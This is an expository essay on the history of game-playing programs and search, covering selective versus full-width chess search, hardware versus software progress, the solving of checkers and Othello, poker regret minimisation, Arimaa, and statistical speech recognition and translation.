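Friedel and Thompson suspected that the team was mainly tuning its method to find the one famous bishop move. Friedel published the story 38 years later, and people applied the method by hand in the test, so it doesn't prove what a working PIONEER would have played. It does show how plausible an explanation based on general principles can sound even when the move is a blunder. The ideas behind PIONEER had some use outside chess. FIDE's *Mikhail Botvinnik* reports that the program helped to plan maintenance at power stations.

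PARADISE ("pattern recognition applied to directing search"), which David Wilkins developed in the late 1970s, got further on a narrower task. Wilkins wrote chess knowledge into the program as rules that looked for patterns on the board and recorded what they might mean. The patterns suggested plans, and a small search checked whether a plan worked. The search considered only moves that served the plan or answered it, so it needed no fixed limit on depth. The program examined tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a human master, and found combinations as long as 19 plies, deeper than any program that searched every move could reach at the time.

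But Wilkins designed PARADISE for sharp middle-game positions that contained a combination. It could not play the quiet moves that make up most of a game, or handle openings and endgames. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a set of statements for a conference panel, Wilkins wrote that chess was small enough for brute force to dominate competitive play. He thought Go would be a better game for research on planning.

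### The cost of discarding a good move

Selective search can save a great deal of work. A program that keeps only seven moves in every position and uses alpha-beta with perfect ordering can look ten plies ahead by scoring about 34,000 final positions. If the same program considered all 35 legal moves, it would have to score about 44,000 to look just five plies ahead.

To benefit from the extra depth, the selective program has to keep the right move at each of the ten plies, including the opponent's best replies. If it does so 95% of the time at each ply, and its errors are independent, it will keep all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). It faces the same problem again on its next turn. Many omissions are harmless because another move is nearly as good, but missing a single reply can lose the queen. A full-width program considers every reply within its search depth, though it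 also makes mistakes, especially about what happens beyond that depth.

Berliner's experimental program, CAPS-II, followed an average of only 1.5 to 3 moves per position and regularly searched to ten plies, when the best programs of the day reached about five. It solved deep problems that those programs could not, but it failed on some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

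McCarthy regretted the loss of forward pruning but agreed that programs played better without it, because early programs sometimes discarded good moves. Searching every move was practical because chess positions have few legal moves and alpha-beta offered a safer way to prune.

Programmers later brought back forward pruning in a safer form. In the null-move method, the program skips the turn of the side to move, then runs a shallower search. If that side still has a very good position after giving the opponent a free move, the program skips the rest of the branch. The method can fail in positions where having to move is a disadvantage, but it relies on a search of the actual position instead of general judgments about which moves look good.

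### Why rules about good moves fail

General opinions about chess moves are unreliable because chess is full of tactical exceptions. Giving up a queen for a knight is nearly always a terrible idea, but in Alekhine's game it forced mate. If one pawn had been missing from the edge of the board, the same sacrifice would have lost. A program with a rule against such sacrifices would miss Alekhine's win, but a rule favoring them whenever the attack looks dynamic would make it lose when the pawn is missing. Programmers could add an exception for the missing pawn, but there would always be more exceptions to add.

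A program that searches a sacrifice and the replies to it doesn't need a rule for judging it, provided it looks far enough ahead. Berliner accepted much of this even while arguing for more knowledge. He wrote that a program can seldom tell from a move's properties alone that the move is correct, so it has to verify the move, usually by searching. But he objected to also using search to discover ideas.

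Chess knowledge also takes time to apply. When alpha-beta works well, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 35, or roughly six. A piece of knowledge that makes a program six times slower therefore loses it about one ply, and improves its play only if it helps more than that ply would. Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that no competitive chess program used AI languages or standard methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. TECH was an extreme case of leaving out knowledge to gain speed. Deep Blue later avoided much of the slowdown by building its chess knowledge into its chips.

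### Faster machines and yearly tournaments

A full-width program searches deeper in the same time on a faster computer, with no change to its code. A selective program also speeds up, but if its screen discards the winning move at the first ply, more speed won't recover it. Its programmers have to improve the screen or let more moves through, and the more moves they let through, the closer the program gets to full-width search. According to FIDE's account of Botvinnik's work, his approach fell short because the selection that early Soviet computers had required became unnecessary once more powerful machines could search comprehensively.

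Thompson, who had built one of the fastest machines, described the leading programs in his 1990 preface as "intensive applications of technology and known techniques".

Regular tournaments also favoured this kind of work. The North American championship took place every year from 1970, so a programmer could make a small change and soon see how the new version did against other programs. Marsland told the 1991 panel that twenty years of championships amounted to a long series of experiments that had identified the methods that worked. He wanted researchers in theorem proving and language translation to compete in the same way.

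Schaeffer, on the same panel, thought the competitions had distorted the research. Speeding up a move generator by 10% brought a quick reward, but a program that learned might take years to become competitive. Ensmenger likewise argues that the methods best suited to winning tournaments drew researchers away from more general ones. Levinson, who was building a pattern-based program that learned from its own games, complained that the standard design had been "so successful that little else has been tried".

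The tournaments therefore compared designs that had received very different amounts of work. By 1990, several teams had spent years refining full-width programs and learning from each other, while PIONEER and PARADISE were largely separate efforts. This makes it hard to know how good a knowledge-based program could have become with the same attention. But the difference in effort can't explain why Slate and Atkin gave up selective search in 1973, when they were champions and most of their rivals used it too.

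### When expert advice made Deep Thought worse

Human chess knowledge caused trouble even when programmers used it only to score positions. Hsu told the 1991 panel that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without significant improvement, and that their changes occasionally made the machine play worse. He concluded that the experts had brought "some of their own prejudices" into the program along with their expertise. He gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

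One possible explanation is that a good player's sense of what a weak pawn is worth depends on how that player calculates. Deep Thought calculated differently, and its search may already have found some of the dangers that the expert wanted to penalise. Adding the penalty would then count the same danger twice. Schaeffer told the panel that nobody understood how search and knowledge interacted or what errors they introduced, so programmers had little theory for predicting which advice would help.

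Hsu proposed limiting experts to telling the program what matters, such as isolated pawns. Statistical procedures could then work out how much it matters from databases of high-quality games. He called the result an almost "knowledge-free" machine, though people would still choose many of the features. Deep Blue's builders departed from this ideal by enlarging its evaluation function with grandmasters' help. Hsu's experience with Deep Thought is therefore better evidence against trusting experts to set the numbers than against using chess knowledge at all.

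### What the experts expected in 1991

On the 1991 panel, Schaeffer expected that conventional methods would not be enough to beat the world champion in a match "for a long time to come." He said it was still easy to set up a position that a computer wouldn't understand at all, even if it were a thousand times faster. Marsland predicted that the champion would lose an informal game to a computer within ten years and a twelve-game match within twenty-five.

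Kasparov lost a formal game to Deep Blue in 1996 and a six-game match in 1997. Marsland's forecast for a single game was right. His forecast for a twelve-game match was very cautious, but nobody tested it exactly, since six games gave Kasparov less time than twelve would have to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses.

Schaeffer was too pessimistic about the date. He had been more optimistic a year earlier, when he and Marsland wrote in the foreword to the 1990 collection that it might take "a few years to defeat Kasparov". Deep Blue used the conventional design and needed much less than a thousandfold increase in speed. Deep Thought had examined about 750,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue averaged about 170 times as many. But Schaeffer had also said programs needed better ways of adding knowledge, and Deep Blue's builders evidently agreed.

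In about 1993, Dr. Dobb's made the closest prediction of when programs would match the best human players. It drew a straight line through the ratings of past programs and another through those of the best players, and the lines met in 1997. It then suggested that parallel hardware might bring the date forward to 1994.

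## How much of the progress came from faster hardware?

Faster hardware accounts for a large part of the progress in computer chess, but researchers can't reduce its share to a single percentage. Some have played a program against copies of itself that search deeper. Others have compared the ratings of past programs with their speeds, or tested new programs at old speeds and old programs at new ones. Comparing past ratings with speeds makes hardware look dominant, while testing programs at another era's speeds suggests that better software contributed about as much or more.

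### The value of one more ply

Ken Thompson measured the effect of search by having Belle play against copies of itself that differed only in search depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results. In 1982, Thompson matched versions one ply apart, at depths from three to eight, and each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points. A year later, he and Joe Condon, who had built Belle with him, played every version from four to nine plies against every other and found an average gain of 217 points per ply. With good pruning, an extra ply takes about six times the work, so these gains come to roughly 280 to 320 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

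In the 1983 experiment, the ratings seemed to rise more slowly from about six plies. But each match lasted only 20 games, which is too few to establish this. A side that scores 80% over 20 games could plausibly have a true lead of between about 90 and more than 600 rating points.

Other programmers repeated the experiment with similar results and similarly short matches. Berliner's team tested both Hitech and Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge. Lotech gained 232 points per ply and Hitech 195. Lotech's larger gain fits the idea that search can make up for missing knowledge, but with 16 games per match the difference could easily be chance.

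Heinz played enough games to detect diminishing returns from deeper search. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and ran 14,650 games between versions whose search depth differed by one ply. The seven-ply version scored 72.5% against the six-ply version, a lead of 169 Elo points. The twelve-ply version scored only 61.9% against the eleven-ply version, a lead of 84. As depth increased, the deeper version's wins fell from 56% to 36% and draws replaced them, while its losses stayed at about 11%. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the gains shrank, but not exactly how fast. He also wanted tests with other programs, in case the result was specific to Fritz 6.

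*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports the same pattern in a very different engine, which uses a neural network that learned by playing itself. The engine rated 1,658 when it chose moves without any search, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, much less than earlier tenfold increases did.

### Sixty years of programs

Self-play isolates the effect of search, but the programs of 1957 and 1997 differed in many other ways too. Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked at the historical record instead. They collected ratings and speeds for 31 programs, from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo in 2019, and fitted a straight line:

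Elo rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

Ten times the compute therefore goes with 242 more Elo points, enough for an expected score of about 80% against the slower program. This is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that the Deep Blue team had used to plan its hardware. Differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Because the ratings cover such a wide range, the other 12% still leaves programs typically about 180 points above or below the fitted line, which is the difference the formula gives for about five times the compute.

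The main weakness of this analysis is that hardware and software improved together. The compute that chess programs used grew by 38% a year on average, or about tenfold every seven years. Meanwhile, programmers found better ways to prune the tree and evaluate positions. If faster machines alone added 120 points every seven years and better software added another 122, the line would still rise by 242 points for every tenfold increase in compute and fit the data just as well.

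Neil Thompson and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their figure for computing power implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They still argue that computing power caused the gains, citing engineers' experiments with extra compute and the large sums people paid for faster machines. Both are good reasons to believe that compute helps, as Belle's games had already shown, but neither shows that it accounts for all 242 points. Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware, because a programmer can raise it by writing faster code for the same machine.

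The same analysis of 104 Go programs gives a nearly identical slope, 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But compute accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go, compared with 88% in chess. One possible reason is that Go software improved suddenly after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that concentrates on moves that have done well in sampled continuations. A sudden improvement in software is easier to distinguish from steady hardware growth than a gradual one is. If so, the 88% for chess may include some gains from software that improved steadily alongside hardware. Noisier data on Go could also explain some of the difference.

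AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a case where the effects of hardware and software were hard to separate. In 2008, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. The association had started using much faster computers with eight times as much memory, and at the same time a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken first place. Two other rating lists also jumped around then without changing their hardware, so the new program must have caused part of the rise. The Swedish jump was larger than the others by roughly 120 points, which is about how much the average program on the Swedish list gained, and the new computers probably explain that part.

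### A modern program at 1994 speed

A more direct test is to run a new program at the speed of an old machine. Hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the leading open-source engine that used conventional search and a handwritten evaluation function. He limited the number of positions it could examine and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. Stockfish still played at a rating of 2850, about Kasparov's level, at a speed equivalent to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, available in home computers from 1994, manages about 70 million.

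The games were actually played, but the 1994 date is an extrapolation. Hippke used published benchmarks to convert positions into instructions per second, and then found the year when a home computer could execute that many. The slowed-down program kept the same amount of memory, which Hippke acknowledges may be unrealistic for very old machines. Hippke estimates that the compute figure could be off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, and the dates by up to two years. At most, better software was worth 100 to 1,000 times the compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

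The comparison with people is less certain, because the slowed-down Stockfish played only other programs. *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Alayan, 2020), a forum discussion of a similar claim, quotes a sceptic who doubted that a program examining 2,000 positions a second could ever beat a grandmaster, since many programs of the 1970s and 1980s had examined 5,000 without doing so. That argument is weak on its own, because the older programs were less well designed. But the sceptic also pointed out that modern engines speculatively discard many moves and may need a deep search to recover from the resulting mistakes. Other engines of the same kind might not exploit those mistakes as a strong human player would.

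In another forum discussion, *The future of computer chess* (2025), Rom77 quotes a later, bolder estimate that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's average of 126 million. A 286, the home-computer processor of the mid-1980s, might reach 100 positions a second, but its memory couldn't hold the neural network that Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions.

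### Old programs on modern machines

The opposite swap is to run an old program on modern hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke played Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a then-current Stockfish on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Modern hardware came nowhere near closing the gap, but the size of the gap can't be estimated from this match because Rebel didn't score even a few draws.

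Hippke then compared two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. In games lasting 30 seconds or less, the older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors had become about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The software gain equals five doublings and the hardware gain three, so on this measure hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or about 38% of the progress.

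Hippke estimates that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress. Eight times the compute raised the older version's rating by 189 Elo points, and Hippke divided this by the difference between the two versions' ratings, which was 631 points in the Stockfish team's tests and 379 on an independent list. But both figures compare the versions on equal or similar hardware, so they include only the software gain. Adding 189 points to each figure to get the total gain lowers compute's share to 23% and 33%. The large gap between the two figures also suggests that testing a program against its own relatives exaggerates rating gains, in which case the gains for Belle and Fritz would be exaggerated too.

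Over a longer period, the software gain looks much larger. *The future of computer chess* also discusses a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from June 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020, before it had a neural network. Both ran on a single core of the same modern hardware, and Fruit lost heavily even with 1,000 times as much time.

### Did the software adapt to bigger machines?

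Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2021 how much of this software progress was adaptation to faster hardware. Programmers tune an engine for the machines people have. A technique that helps only after an engine has searched millions of positions would have been useless on a 1990s home computer, so a programmer who thought of it then would have had no reason to keep it. Such a technique makes modern software look much better than old software only when both run on a modern machine.

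Christiano's proposed test therefore compares the old and new engines on both old and modern machines. Suppose, hypothetically, that the new engine can match the old one on the old machine with 1% of the compute. The new software is then 100 times as efficient at the old scale. Suppose also that the old engine would need 10,000 times the compute of a modern machine to match the new engine running there. The new software is then 10,000 times as efficient at the modern scale, and the extra factor of 100 comes from its adaptation to faster hardware. Hippke's failed match with Rebel shows why the modern-scale figure is hard to measure in chess.

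In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three old SAT solvers and three modern ones on computers from both 1999 and 2019. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Like a chess program, it may have to search an enormous number of possibilities. The table shows how many of 200 formulas each solver solved, with a limit of 15 minutes per formula.

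| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The modern solvers on the old computer solved 77 to 106 formulas, and the old solvers on the modern computer solved 71 to 93. Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms had at least as much effect as progress in hardware.

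The individual results also suggest a good deal of adaptation to newer hardware. MapleSat19 solved only four more formulas than Grasp, a solver 23 years older, on the 1999 computer, but 119 more on the 2019 computer. Grasp itself solved only three more formulas on the newer computer than on the older one. However, Glucose did much better than MapleSat19 on the 1999 computer, so adaptation can't explain all of the software gain. Fichte and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the choice of formulas and solvers. They picked formulas that were within reach of the old computer, and could test only solvers that still existed and ran.

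Adaptation may matter even more for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much less compute new training methods need to reach the same performance. Two changes accounted for 88% of the estimated improvement between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as compute grows, so they would have helped much less with small models. The estimate relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

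In chess, the evidence for adaptation is mixed. Hippke found that Stockfish 8's advantage shrank at the speeds of 1980s machines, as Christiano's idea would predict, but Hippke's explanation is that no algorithm can do much on such slow hardware. Recent ratings are weak evidence against adaptation. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tested successive versions of Stockfish on the same processor, so only the software changed. From Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the rating rose by 521 points in games with about eight seconds per side, but by only 356 with about two and a half minutes. If the newer versions mainly exploited extra compute, they should have gained more in the longer games. The evidence is weak because stronger play also produces more draws, which shrink rating differences.

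Chess software has kept improving quickly. Stockfish's developers report that version 17, from 2024, can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14, from 2021, at roughly the same quality. That is a speedup of about 75% a year, twice the average rate at which chess programs' compute grew between 1957 and 2019. In the developers' tests, version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18.

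Some of this progress depended on hardware in ways that no swap can measure. In the argument over Fruit's defeat, the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected that Stockfish's methods had become practical only with large memories and fast processors. For example, Stockfish builds up knowledge about a position during the first milliseconds of its search and uses it to guide the rest. The contributor syzygy replied that Stockfish would have run well on a 2005 computer and crushed the best engines of the time. But syzygy agreed that faster hardware had helped in another way, by letting programmers test each small change to an engine over a very large number of quick games.

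## Which other challenges fell to search and computation?

Computers overtook the best human players of checkers and Othello in the 1990s, around the same time as chess. In 2015 they also won at Arimaa, a game designed to prevent that. Large-scale computation also produced a nearly perfect player for one form of poker and changed how machines recognise speech and translate languages. Some programs enumerated possibilities until they had a proof. Others combined search with an evaluation function, or drew their knowledge from statistics on a large body of data.

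### Three degrees of solution

Game researchers distinguish three degrees of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex is the usual example. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An extra stone never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy and win too. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. Because draws are impossible, the first player must have one, but on large boards nobody knows what it is. Shannon's proof about chess with passing is similar.

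A weak solution also requires a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position against any opponent, using a reasonable amount of computing. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) provides one for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. Of the first player's seven opening moves, one wins, two draw and four lose.

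A program with only a weak solution may fail to punish a blunder, because the proof didn't need to cover the positions that follow it. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, proposes a solution between weak and strong that covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly. For Connect Four, this requires thousands of times fewer positions than a strong solution.

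### Checkers: Samuel's learner and Chinook

Arthur Samuel of IBM used checkers to study how a machine could learn. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains that he preferred it to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His program used minimax and scored positions with a weighted sum of features. It normally looked at least three plies ahead, and up to twenty when captures were pending.

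In one form of learning, the program stored positions from its games along with the scores its search had given them. If a three-ply search ended at a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-ply search, the program effectively looked six plies ahead while searching only three. It stored the new score too, so later searches could look even further ahead.

Early versions of Samuel's checkers program had trouble finishing won games. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to another winning position, so the program's scores did not favor moves that made progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly at every ply, which made a quick win score higher than a slow one.

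Samuel's program could also learn the weights in its scoring formula. He gave it a list of features that might matter, but not their correct weights or even whether each feature was good or bad. After eight to ten hours of play, the program could play better than he could. He refused to give it standard openings or other human advice, because that would have obscured what it had learned.

In 1963 Samuel's checkers program won a single game against Robert Nealey, a capable player, and exaggerated reports left many people thinking that computers had solved checkers. But four years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that the program still couldn't outplay masters.

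Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reports that Schaeffer had written a leading chess program but turned to checkers as IBM prepared to put far more resources into chess. He wanted to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost between three and five games in about forty years, according to the team's differing counts.

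Chinook qualified to challenge Tinsley in 1990. The checkers federations refused to let a computer play for the human title, so Tinsley resigned it and agreed to play anyway. The federations created a separate title for the match. Tinsley won the 1992 match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. One of his wins was a forfeit after a computer fault, and another came after the team had set Chinook to play aggressively to catch up. In the 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and he died of cancer the following year. Chinook became champion without beating him in a match. It then kept the title against Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player.

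Unlike Samuel, Schaeffer's team gave Chinook all the help they could. They tuned its evaluation by hand because neural networks and other automatic methods had done worse. Chinook searched at least 19 plies and used a large library of openings. By 1994 it also had databases that gave the result under perfect play for 148 billion endgame positions, and these overturned some long-held opinions about standard endings. But Tinsley could correctly analyse positions that would have taken more than 60 plies of search, so he evidently found good moves in some way that Chinook could not.

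### How the checkers proof met in the middle

No human could beat a perfect checkers player, so building one would settle what the Tinsley matches had left open. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced a weak solution, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions.

The team could not store the result of every position, which would have taken about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. An alpha-beta search from the start of the game was also impractical, because it would have had to examine about 10^21 positions even on very optimistic assumptions about the game and the pruning. The team therefore combined a forward search from the start with a backward search from the end of the game.

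The backward part began with one piece on the board, where the side with the piece has won. From a position with two pieces, every line of play either repeats itself, which is a draw, or reaches a one-piece position with a known result. The program worked out all the two-piece positions this way, then the three-piece positions, and so on up to ten pieces. The finished database held the perfect-play results of 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The first databases for up to eight pieces had taken seven years to compute, but when the team restarted the project in 2001, recomputing them took a month.

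The forward search only had to connect the starting position to this database. That was much easier than playing games out to the end, because checkers players must capture when they can, and pieces leave the board quickly. One program kept the top of the proof tree, chose which positions to investigate next, and sent them to other computers, about 50 on average in the final year. Each computer first tried Chinook's ordinary search for about 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, the computer spent about 100 seconds on a method that repeatedly expands the position that seems to need the least further work to complete a proof.

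The managing program first assumed that Chinook was right about any position it scored as clearly winning or losing. This produced a rough outline of the whole proof. The program then raised the standard for "clearly" in steps until no estimates remained. A bad estimate could therefore waste time, but it couldn't end up in the finished proof.

As with alpha-beta, the proof needed only one good move for the player guaranteed a draw, but every reply by the opponent. The team had to solve just 19 of roughly 300 three-move openings. The forward search took about 10^14 positions. Assuming no position was searched twice, the search and the database together covered at most about one in every 3.6 million positions in the game.

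Schaeffer and colleagues call the result compelling evidence for approaches that use little knowledge. This is fair for the proof itself, which rests on the rules and not on anyone's judgement of a position, but knowledge helped them find it. They started the search along a line of play that experts considered best, and used Chinook's hand-tuned scores to help decide where to look next.

Grandmasters had expected the draw for decades. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told Scientific American that the solver determines only whether a move wins, and "can't 'explain' what it knows".

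### Othello: learned weights, then a proof

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to nil in 1997. It used alpha-beta search, with an evaluation function based on patterns of squares that Buro chose, such as corners and diagonals. A statistical procedure fitted about 1.5 million weights for these patterns to 11 million scored positions, mostly from games the program had played against itself.

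With these weights, Logistello looking only three plies ahead was about as strong as Bill, a leading program of the 1980s, looking eight or nine plies ahead. Better evaluation was therefore worth five or six plies, far more than doubling the computer's speed would have gained. Buro thought people were at a particular disadvantage in Othello because the board changes so much with each move that looking ahead is very hard.

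*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. An endgame database is much less help than in checkers, because an Othello board fills up and leaves a vast number of possible endings. Takizawa instead used Edax, a strong existing program, to guess the results of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. If the guesses were right for 2,587 of them, the game had to be a draw. Takizawa proved all 2,587 guesses correct by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever a result contradicted an estimate, the program worked out which further positions it needed to solve.

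The computation searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, out of roughly 10^28 in the game. Much of the effort went into positions where one side already seemed well ahead, which a human expert would have dismissed but the proof had to cover. Takizawa says the result only just qualifies as a weak solution, because playing some positions correctly still takes a lot of computing.

Beating people at a game takes much less than solving it. Programs have beaten the best Go players on the full 19×19 board since 2016, yet *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) calls a complete solution for the 6×6 board "beyond reach without a qualitative advance".

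### Poker: playing against regret

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a program can't give each position a single value and choose the best move by minimax. A player who always bets strong hands and always folds weak ones becomes predictable. A good player has to mix actions at random in the right proportions, including some bluffs.

In 2015 another University of Alberta team announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form with fixed bet sizes. The program started with no poker strategy and played both sides repeatedly. At each decision, it kept a running total of its regret for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the mixture it actually used. After each round it updated the total:

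new regret = max(0, old regret + value of the action − value of the mixture).

The calculation also weighted each decision by how likely the deal and the opponent's play were to lead there. The program then chose actions in proportion to their regret. Suppose folding would lose one chip, calling would break even and raising would win one, and the program has been choosing equally among them. Its choices average zero chips, so only raising has positive regret, and next time the program always raises. The opponent then adapts, perhaps by calling more often, which makes raising less profitable, and another action starts to accumulate regret. Over many rounds, the two sides approach strategies that neither can improve on by changing alone.

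Most programs of this kind updated only a sample of the possible hands in each round. Cepheus updated all of them in each of 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores. The remaining error was less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. To illustrate this, the team imagined someone playing perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years. Even after those roughly 60 million hands, the results wouldn't reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player.

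The poker program Cepheus is a fairly pure example of brute force, and players still learned from it. The dealer has an advantage of about 0.09 big blinds per hand. Players had long argued about whether the dealer should ever open by just calling, and Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time. It also plays more hands as the non-dealer than most people do.

### Arimaa: a game against brute force

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the game Arimaa after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Syed and Syed (2003) wanted a game that was quick for people to learn but hard for computers to play by brute-force tree search, and they hoped it would encourage "new and different approaches". People can play it with a chess set. Each side chooses how to arrange its pieces at the start, then tries to get one of its weakest pieces across the board. A turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide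 among the pieces in any way, and stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones.

Arimaa's four-step turns make brute-force search very difficult. Fotland (2006), in *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program*, put the number of distinct moves at 20,000 to 30,000 per turn, against about 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would search only four plies in Arimaa with the effort that would take it to about eleven in chess.

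Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human Arimaa player before 2020. Programs had to run on ordinary desktop hardware, so nobody could win with a special-purpose machine like Deep Blue. ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* reports that Syed beat Fotland's program Bomb eight games to nil in the first challenge.

David Wu's program Sharp won the Arimaa challenge in 2015, taking seven of its nine games against three strong players. Like chess programs, it used alpha-beta search. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu credits its success to a much more selective search and a better evaluation of positions. He had earlier worked on ranking moves by how closely they resembled expert players' moves, which lets a program spend its time on a small fraction of the legal moves. He told Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile David Wu AB 11* that one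 experiment that year had produced a huge improvement, so the final advance came at least partly from software.

Syed partly achieved his aim. Simple brute force was not enough to win at Arimaa, and programs took twelve years to win the prize. But the winning approach revived an old method, the selective search that chess programmers had largely abandoned. Arimaa has far too many legal moves to search them all, so searching only the promising ones was worth the risk of missing a good move.

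The result is also weaker evidence about human ability than Deep Blue's win was. Chess players had centuries of theory, whereas Arimaa was thirteen years old and had few serious players. Wu said after winning that people were still learning and refining their strategy.

### Speech and translation

Speech has no rulebook that defines the right answer. Many researchers in the 1970s tried to write down what people know about sounds, grammar and meaning, and to build recognisers from those rules. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound recording A, their system looked for the word sequence W that maximised

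P(W) × P(A | W).

The second term is the probability of that sound if someone says those words, and the group estimated it from recordings. The first is the probability that someone would say those words, which they estimated by counting how often each word followed the two before it in a large collection of text. "Two" and "to" sound identical, but "want to go" is far more common than "want two go", so the system gives it a higher probability. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 8 trillion possible three-word sequences. Most never appear in the collection, and for those the system used counts of pairs and single words. By the mid-1980s it could take dictation with a vocabulary of that size, although speakers had to pause between words.

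The group then applied the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the recording and English as the language to recover. Its data came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in both languages. The program had no dictionary or grammar, and began by treating every English word in a sentence as an equally likely match for every French word in its translation. If "maison" kept appearing with "house" while the other words varied, the estimated probability of that match rose.

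In a test the IBM group published in 1990, the program translated 35 of 73 French sentences acceptably, using a vocabulary of 1,000 English words. In later US government trials, judges found its successor more fluent than Systran, a leading rule-based system, but less faithful to the meaning. Statistical methods came to dominate both fields, and today's language models still learn largely by predicting the next word.

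Linguists objected to this approach long before it worked. In 1957, Noam Chomsky argued that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, but that a statistical model would rule out both because neither had ever occurred in English. The argument holds for a model that only counts whole sentences or exact word sequences. But in 2000, Fernando Pereira trained a model that also grouped words by the words they appear with, and it gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

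A reviewer of the IBM group's 1988 conference paper on translation complained more broadly that "the crude force of computers is not science." Chomsky has likewise argued that predicting data is different from explaining it. This objection is harder to answer, because a program can use a table of word counts to choose the right word without explaining why English speakers find one sentence grammatical and another not. But it is an objection to the method as science, and IBM was trying to build a machine that worked. Jelinek used to joke that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist, but the group later added some analysis of word forms and grammar to its translation system.

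| Case | Insight sought | Method that won | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | How a machine could learn from experience | Deep search, hand-tuned evaluation and endgame databases; then a proof from both ends | Perfect play is a draw, and some standard endgame analysis was wrong |
| Othello | Mainly how to play well, and later the result of perfect play | Search with statistically fitted weights; then a proof by forward search | Good weights can be worth several plies, and perfect play is a draw |
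| Heads-up limit hold'em | How to play well with hidden cards | Repeated self-play that reduced regret | The size of the dealer's advantage, and when to call, raise or fold |
| Arimaa | New approaches to computer game playing | Selective alpha-beta search with better evaluation | Selection pays when there are too many moves to search them all |
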